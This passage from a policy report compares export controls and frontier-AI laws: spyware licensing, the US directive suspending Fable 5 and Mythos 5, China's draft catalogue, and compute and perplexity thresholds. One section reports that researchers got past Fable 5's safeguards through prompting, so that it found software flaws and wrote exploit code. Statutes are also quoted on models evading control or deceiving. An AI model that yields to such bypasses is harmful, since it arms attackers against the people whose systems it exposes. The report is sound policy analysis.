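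The intrusion entry has its own gaps. Under the department's guidance, the entry does not cover a program that is itself intrusion software, even if it also commands other intrusion software. The department also says that American export regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services, and that running a testing tool abroad from a server in the United States is not an export. A company that sold hacking as a service and kept its controlling software at home might therefore need no licence under this entry, though stricter rules on military items could apply. Renting out chips over the internet took advantage of a similar gap.

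### What happened to the spyware trade

Listing intrusion software led to looser licensing for Hacking Team. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* reports that Italy had earlier cited human rights when it used a "catch-all", an end-use control on unlisted goods, to make the company seek permission for every export. Hacking Team warned officials that this could destroy the company. In April 2015, three months after the EU-wide control took effect, the Italian ministry gave it a global licence. The company still had to report the countries it exported to, which included Egypt.

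That summer, somebody broke into Hacking Team's systems and published its customer list. Italy revoked the global licence in 2016 without a public explanation. According to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016), the Italian newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* reported that the company would need separate approval for 46 countries, and the company's spokesman said he expected to receive approvals. New owners took over the business in 2019, and it became part of Memento Labs.

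In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023), Munich prosecutors said that the licence requirement posed an "existential threat" to the FinFisher group. They allege that its managers put sales outside the EU through a company in Bulgaria, without a licence, while continuing to run everything from Munich. At the end of January 2015 the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey. The contract named the Bulgarian company as seller and a customs directorate in Ankara as buyer. According to the prosecutors, the directorate did not exist and the real customer was Turkey's secret service.

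In 2017 FinSpy appeared on a fake website for the Turkish opposition. Four campaign groups filed a criminal complaint, prosecutors searched FinFisher's offices in 2020, and the company filed for insolvency in early 2022. Prosecutors charged four former managers in May 2023. The control thus contributed to the end of one major seller, but only seven years after the contract and once outside experts had analysed the spyware.

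Neither company is known to have redesigned its product to escape the definition, whereas Nvidia redesigned its chips within weeks. Two cases are few, but they fit the expectation that sellers can't easily remove a function customers pay for. The sellers found it easier to obtain a generous licence or, if the prosecutors are right, to disguise who was selling to whom.

The trade in surveillance technology continues, and Halim (2026), in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA*, describes weak EU export controls that leave it largely unchecked. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but automatically adopts its lists. In early 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more strictly, but a few months later it substantially relaxed its licensing requirements. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the most notorious spyware of recent years.

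Export controls also do not govern how a state uses spyware after acquiring it, and they do not restrict EU companies' sales to customers in other member states. In *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) counts at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament who have been targets of commercial spyware. Someone used Pegasus to hack the device of one of these members while he was serving on the Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus.

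In 2021 the EU added an end-use control on unlisted surveillance goods that buyers may use for internal repression. Officials were still working out how to apply such rules in March 2026, when SIPRI published the *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann 2026) for governments that support a code of practice on commercial hacking tools.

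## Export controls on AI models and agents

A general-purpose AI model can find security flaws and write programs that exploit them, as specialised hacking tools do, but its developer also sells it for drafting letters and reviewing accounts. People abroad can run such a model on their own computers if they have a copy of its weights. Otherwise they need hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. Agents often reach a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, so the scaffold may run on one company's computers and the model on another's.

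Since January 2025 the United States has tried to control exports of AI models, first by setting a compute threshold and then by naming two products. In October 2026 China proposed a list that combines thresholds with functions and uses.

### A threshold for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the rule imagined for the coding agent Mender. Exporters needed a licence to send those weights almost anywhere, but companies based in the United States and a small group of allies could use an exception.

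A developer could apply this test easily, because it knows how much computing it used. But 4E091 restricted only the transfer of a model's weights, so it did not apply when a foreign customer used the model through an API, however dangerous the answers were. The entry also took no account of the scaffold and tools that turn a model into an agent.

The entry did not cover published weights, or unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the exclusion for published weights left most open-source AI development free of the new controls. A company therefore needed a licence to send weights privately to a laboratory in India, but not to post them online, where anyone, including that laboratory, could download them.

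The exemption for open-weight models has some justification. Nobody can recall a published file, and American export rules generally exempt published information. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training also has little reason to give the model away just to avoid a licence. The exclusion for weaker closed models kept the control from blocking American sales of models no more capable than those foreigners could already download. It also meant that each stronger open-weight release would have removed the control from closed models weaker than it.

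Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The protests were against the rule as a whole, so they are weak evidence about whether its definition of weights would have worked.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats that announcement as the repeal of the rule, but 4E091 stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026. The regulations therefore still defined controlled weights when the Commerce Department wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, but the department had promised not to enforce that definition and sent a letter instead.

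### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, he required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The requirement covered deemed exports, in which a company releases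 controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. American rules treat such a release as an export to that person's country.

BIS can use such an "is informed" letter to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. This is quick because officials don't have to write a general definition or invite comments. The law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced available).

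The US government's directive to suspend foreigners' access to both models also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as the older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

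If Mender had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped working that evening for every customer, including those in the United States. But the directive named two models and did not restrict what the agent could do, so Mender's maker could have switched the scaffold to Opus 4.8 within hours, and Mender would have continued altering live software with the same permissions. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to search for agents and internal tools that call a controlled model indirectly, since a foreign employee may gain access through them.

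### Other models could do the same thing

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from 2025.

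Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. The tests weaken the case for treating this particular bypass as an emergency, but they do not show that Haiku 4.5 equals the model behind Fable 5 once its safeguards are gone. A government could reasonably have worried that somebody would find a better bypass, but the Commerce Department did not make that argument in public.

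On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted open-weight models also had it, and whether the department had tested all models against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

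A competitor could see that its model was not named but could not tell what might cause the department to name it next, so the list did not give everyone the certainty that a list of products is supposed to provide.

### How the directive ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June. Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5.

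*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that access began returning the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the reported technique and made commitments to the government, including early access to powerful new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. Neither the filter nor the commitments changed what the underlying model could do, so the controls ended because of how Anthropic would supply it.

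The department did not set a general rule. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the United States for lacking an open and settled procedure for restricting a company's model. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without any licence requirement. Its lawyers suggest that BIS could instead publish technical parameters in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know what concerned the government.

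### Is hosted access an export?

The directive also raised a legal question that 4E091 had avoided, which is whether using a hosted model counts as a "release" of it. American rules on deemed exports apply to a release of technology or source code, but a person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives text without seeing the weights, the design or the source code. Harvard Law Review's essay argues that calling such an ordinary exchange a release of the model is a considerable stretch. BIS had explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access does not reveal the underlying technology. The situation is different for an Anthropic engineer, who works directly with the weights.

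BIS's older opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 and notes that all three were still on the bureau's website. The 2014 opinion concerned controlled software that customers could use only on the provider's servers, according to DeButts, who wrote about it when it came out. BIS decided that giving customers this access did not export the software to them, and access to a hosted AI model looks very similar.

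Mayer Brown also reads the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS needs new authority. A pending bill is fairly weak evidence of what existing law means, since Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. The opinions are better evidence because BIS wrote them and companies relied on them.

The government's most plausible reply is that access to a model amounts to release if it lets a competitor reconstruct much of the technology through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a strong model's answers to an enormous number of questions, which transfers some of its abilities without copying its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

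Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The legal point is good, but it may understate how much easier distillation has made this kind of copying. Distillation still takes a great many requests, so limiting how much any customer can extract would address it more narrowly than requiring a licence for every foreigner who asks a question.

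The essay also discusses another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who suggests that a model's individual answers may count as technology if they contain information needed to develop another controlled item. Instructions for building intrusion software might qualify, for instance. This theory would bring the control much closer to function, because the control would depend on what an answer allows its reader to do. It would also avoid the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

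The provisions Lutnick cited fit the order poorly. One lets BIS require licences when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using that provision worldwide. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process the statute requires for them.

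Anthropic's argument also has a weak point. Harvard Law Review suggests that the company might have relied on an exemption for software already distributed widely, but that is hard to reconcile with the claim that users of a hosted model never receive the software. A lawyer can argue both in the alternative, but a court that accepted the claim about users would have difficulty finding that Anthropic had distributed any software.

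On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. The extent of those powers matters for any rule about agents, because an export law that covers only transfers of technology misses most foreign use of American models. With hosted access, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the technology stays in one place while the capability becomes available worldwide.

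### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, or Announcement No. 48, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The rest concern medicine and solar power. Companies could not export the banned technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones.

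For large models, the draft uses three alternative tests, so meeting any one of them is enough:

- training compute of 10^26 operations
- two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights
- a place in the global top ten

The 2022 US chip controls covered only chips that met every condition, so Nvidia avoided them by changing a chip so that it no longer met one. A Chinese developer would have to stay below all three thresholds to avoid control.

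The tests for size and compute can give different results for the same model. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the network for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training compute, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, and it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^24 operations. The model had half the parameters needed to reach the Chinese limit but only 3 per cent of the compute. A developer could double the size of such a model and cross the parameter limit while remaining far below the compute limit.

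Unlike the other two limits, the ranking needs no revision as models improve, because it always refers to the current leaders. But a model's rank depends on its competitors. If a Chinese model is ninth when its developer applies for a licence, and American companies release two better models the following month, it falls to eleventh. If it is also below the other two limits, it is no longer covered, even though its capabilities have not changed. A ranking therefore suits a government that wants to protect a national lead in technology much better than one that wants to prevent harm, since the eleventh-best model may still be good enough to attack a power station.

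### Entries for what agents do

The draft has separate entries for planning, coordination among several agents and tool use, and it uses benchmark results to set the level at which controls begin. These entries come closer to a function-based definition of an agent than either American measure does, because they cover the abilities that turn a model's text into a series of actions. A company cannot remove planning or tool use from an agent without losing most of what its customers pay for.

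A benchmark makes such a function measurable, but it also makes part of the definition a threshold again. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with the commerce ministry's spokesperson. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, so a company whose agent scores near the threshold would have a reason to test it with a basic scaffold and let the foreign buyer add a better one later.

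The outright bans define what they cover in several ways. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes a ban on the core technologies of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data. This ban depends on how a developer made the model. Another ban depends on use and covers agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs. Under it, the same scheduling agent might be free for export when a department store runs it but banned when a defence ministry does.

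Xinhua's interview also describes a ban by function, on technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it, presumably to make the code harder for security software to recognise. Technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities would be restricted rather than banned. The two entries are meant to separate attack from defence, which Wassenaar's definition of intrusion software failed to do. The distinction is clear enough for a program that only looks for flaws, but less clear for the behaviour in Amazon's report, where Fable 5 found vulnerabilities and then wrote code to exploit one, as defenders also do.

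The draft had some legal force from the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any listed technology, and this includes exports already under way. The duty continues after the public consultation, which closed on 15 November. A company must register if it sells the technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or owns it and comes under foreign control. The rule covers takeovers because a foreign company could otherwise acquire an agent by buying the Chinese firm that makes it. According to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Chinese officials had already used investment rules earlier in 2026 to block a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus.

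### API access and local deployment

China's line between access and export is nearly the reverse of the one in Lutnick's letter. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Letting foreign customers use a restricted large model through an API, app, website or online software is not a technology export. The control on large models also doesn't cover light versions that run on a customer's own device. But a Chinese company that installs a restricted model on computers abroad is exporting the technology and needs a licence.

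Suppose a Chinese developer sells a customer-service model to a bank in Brazil. The developer needs a licence if it installs the model in the bank's own data centre in São Paulo, but not if the bank sends its requests to servers in Shanghai. Putting the model on a cloud that the developer owns in Brazil also counts as an export, but the spokesperson said that automatic licences could apply to such cases because the risks are easier to control.

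This rule protects the technology from copying but still lets foreigners use it. An attacker in another country could use a model hosted in Shanghai to break into a computer without anyone exporting anything. The developer could at least watch for such misuse and cut the user off, which it cannot do once the weights are on somebody else's machine. China's rule therefore has a better security rationale than it first appears to, but it relies on the developer to monitor use.

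The spokesperson's answer was about large models. An agent sold as an online service seems to fit the same description, but the agent entries cover separate technologies, and the answer does not settle how those entries apply to a scaffold that runs in China and controls tools abroad.

### Smaller models and public weights

The three controls differ most in how they treat models that can do the same work as the ones they restrict.

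| | 4E091 | June 2026 directive | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign use through an API | Free | Licence | Free for large models |
| A smaller model that matches the controlled one | Free if below 10^26 operations | Free until another letter | Large models caught by rank if in the top ten; agents caught by benchmark |
| Weights already public | Free | Not addressed | Free |

Smaller models catch up with larger ones partly through better training methods and partly through distillation, which also uses far less compute than training the original model did. A threshold on compute or size fails in both cases because the developer reaches the capability while staying below the threshold. Of these measures, only the Chinese benchmarks for agents would still cover the capability in a smaller product, and only if the tests measured it well.

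Public weights are harder to control because they cannot be recalled, however well a rule defines them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every user in one evening because it ran the model itself, but Moonshot AI could not do the same with Kimi K2 because people have already downloaded its weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one possible chokepoint, because serving a large open-weight model to many users takes many chips, and American rules already cover chips and data centres. However, a single attacker may need only a few chips.

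The Chinese draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. It also offers automatic licences for new open-source releases, so a company can generally export as soon as it reports. Open-source release thus gets the easiest licence, although it is the one kind of export that nobody can reverse. This makes sense as industrial policy, because China wants foreign developers to build on its open models. It is harder to reconcile with the ministry's stated aim of preventing AI technology from spreading out of control, although the automatic licence presumably does not cover technology whose export is banned outright.

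Some critics conclude that controls on models achieve little. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that American export controls cannot keep the most advanced AI from spreading. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that China has announced two or three programs with similar results in finding vulnerabilities, and that foreign customers can turn to cheap open-weight models. Both arguments are stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. Defenders who get a powerful model some weeks before everyone else can use it to repair their systems, though the letter of 26 June gave the listed organisations a lead of only about five days before Fable 5 returned.

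An American rule on publishing weights would also raise a First Amendment question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing regime protect free speech. American courts generally expect officials who license speech to follow definite standards. A published threshold or benchmark could meet that expectation more easily than a confidential letter that names a product and gives no reason.

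## Frontier-model laws: training compute in place of capability

Legislators want to regulate frontier models because of what they may be able to do, such as help somebody make a weapon or attack computer networks without supervision. Yet their laws mostly decide which models to cover by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by function, as one that performs well at tasks that threaten security, such as carrying out powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Because there was no agreed test for these abilities, the order made companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department could set better technical conditions.

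President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted a different compute threshold, and California's legislature had passed a bill, SB 1047, that used the order's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a successor bill that used the same threshold.

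### The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Every provider must supply documentation about its model. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

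Under Article 51, a model belongs to this stricter group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. This is a definition by function, but like the global ranking in China's draft export catalogue, it is relative and changes as the leading models improve. A provider may not know in advance whether its next model will qualify, so Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

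The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The provider may then argue that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company whose expensive model performs poorly might submit test results showing that the model is far behind the leading ones. The burden is on the provider, and the Commission can reject the argument.

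The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider: the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, results on capability tests, reach among businesses and number of users. The item on capability tests includes the model's "level of autonomy" and "the tools it has access to". The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model because it works unusually well as an agent. But tools belong to the system around a model, as Osmond and Jego stressed.

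The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. A model below 10^25 stays out of the stricter group until the Commission acts, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bans even an unlisted poison from the start.

### Three American state laws

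California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

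Earlier versions of the bill gave capability a larger role. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators addressed opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold, merging the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had proposed the $100 million test in an earlier analysis to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

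The definition of catastrophic risk still describes functions. It covers a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through acts such as helping to make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". The last describes a dangerous agent quite well. But the law applies the definition only to frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could do the same damage without being covered.

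The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from these at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 10^26 threshold and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

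Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, the kind of requirement that California's legislators had dropped. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to change the threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but under the final version the Department of Technology only makes recommendations. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and more are due every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would have to amend the law to adopt them.

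### How the laws count fine-tuning

After pretraining a model to predict a huge amount of text, a developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples. A law that counted only pretraining compute would leave out much of the training that makes a model useful as an agent.

SB 53 counts training compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU AI Act's recitals also count compute used to generate synthetic training data.

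The total is harder to apply when two companies do the training. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and another spends 2 × 10^25 on turning it into a coding agent. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the agent appears to be a frontier model in California. But the statute, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company did. Read literally, SB 53 would apply to the model but impose no duties on anybody.

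In the EU, the original model would be far above the 10^25 threshold. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here a third is 3 × 10^25, so the second company would probably not have the duties of a model provider, though the first still would.

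### Why legislators chose compute

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* tells the Department of Technology that a better definition should let developers find out before training whether the law covers them, use a simple test, and produce a result that people outside the company can verify.

Compute does well on the first two. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use. It can't know in advance what the finished model will be able to do. Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended compute thresholds in 2024 for this reason, but as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The EU's rebuttal and designation procedures follow this approach, but the state laws do not.

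A high threshold also covers few companies. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53 for sparing smaller companies, provided that California keeps its definition of the frontier up to date.

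The weak point of compute thresholds is outside verification. Companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, and nobody can work it out reliably from the finished model, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, spending and prices.

### What the operation count leaves out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines the results of many tests on one scale to compare models from different years. It estimates that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and about 10^25 after fifteen months, when New York's law takes effect.

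Conversely, the law firm Orrick points out in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that faster hardware and heavier investment may push more models over a fixed threshold, so that the law covers developers the legislature did not have in mind. A company with plenty of chips and poor methods may cross the threshold with a mediocre model while a more efficient competitor stays below it with a better one.

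Distillation lowers the compute count further, even though the EU includes the compute used to generate training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so generating two trillion tokens of training data would take about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4 per cent of the EU threshold. New York's 2025 bill dealt with distillation more directly by covering a distilled model because of the model it came from.

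These totals exclude the compute that customers use to run a finished model, although an agent that reasons at length and makes many attempts may succeed where the same model's first answer would fail.

### Kaplan's figures and the 10^26 line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

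backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes later training as well as pretraining. Counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore does not bring these models over the threshold. They are not frontier models under SB 53, and any other law that relies only on a total of 10^26 operations would not cover them either. A clause on distillation might still cover some of them.

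Anthropic did not say which models these were. One reply to backslashN's post points out that "most" allows for the possibility that Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, took more compute. If they did, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and has to publish a framework, but California would require a transparency report for one model and not for another that may be nearly as capable. The EU's lower threshold probably works better, because its presumption covers any model that took more than a tenth of the Californian figure.

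McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 operations had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulators' reach. Anthropic had supported SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes its training is more efficient. If so, the company is arguing against its own short-term interest. A revenue test would still exempt most small companies at the lower threshold, but if progress is sixfold a year, the change makes up for only about fifteen months of it.

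### Regulating the company instead of the model

Policy writer Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, and identify them by features of the business, such as spending on AI research and development. Banking law works similarly. A supervisor examines a bank's management and controls as a whole and does not decide separately whether each loan is large enough to regulate.

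They favor rules about the company partly because they expect compute thresholds to fit badly as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on compute at the time of use. They also point out that a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and that poor security or pressure on staff to keep quiet can affect every model it has. A rule about the company can deal with these problems without first identifying which model is dangerous.

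Kaplan's figures support this proposal. A rule that applied to Anthropic would cover all its models, whether training them took 10^25 or 10^27 operations, so the company could not avoid the rule by training more efficiently. SB 53 already partly takes this approach with its revenue test, which includes affiliates so that a developer can't avoid it by splitting into smaller companies. But revenue is a poor guide to research. By 2025 the laboratory Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars and had no product on sale. A test based on research spending would identify such a company sooner.

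Company-based rules are weakest where capability spreads beyond large companies. A small developer that distilled a frontier model, or built a dangerous agent on public weights, might spend too little to be covered. The maker of Mender, the imagined coding agent, would almost certainly be exempt, even though it decides which commands Mender may run. The approach is therefore better suited to duties that only a large developer can carry out, such as securing its weights and overseeing internal use, than to rules about what agents may do once they are on sale.

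### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another replacement on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that new abilities come mainly from models getting better at predicting text, so developers should measure that directly. Perplexity does this for text that the model did not see in training. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the tester records the probability *p* of the token that actually follows:

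log-perplexity = average of −ln *p* over all tokens

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers also call this measure pretraining loss when the model has only been pretrained.

Pachocki suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's own test. A perplexity limit answers the most serious objection to counting compute, because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if the number of operations stays the same.

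OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is therefore a voluntary standard that still lacks its most important terms.

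A limit would need frequent review. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found from OpenAI's scores for 13 models that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the earlier rate, but would take about seven weeks at the recent one.

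Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with values of −ln *p* that add up to 12 for each. A model that splits the sentence into 12 tokens averages 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 16 averages 0.75. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit than they are. Testers could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same text.

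Kaplan welcomed the proposal but made three objections, which are detailed in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技). The first is that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models on pretraining loss and on a score for overall capability. Its comparison of GPT-4o and o3 comes from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

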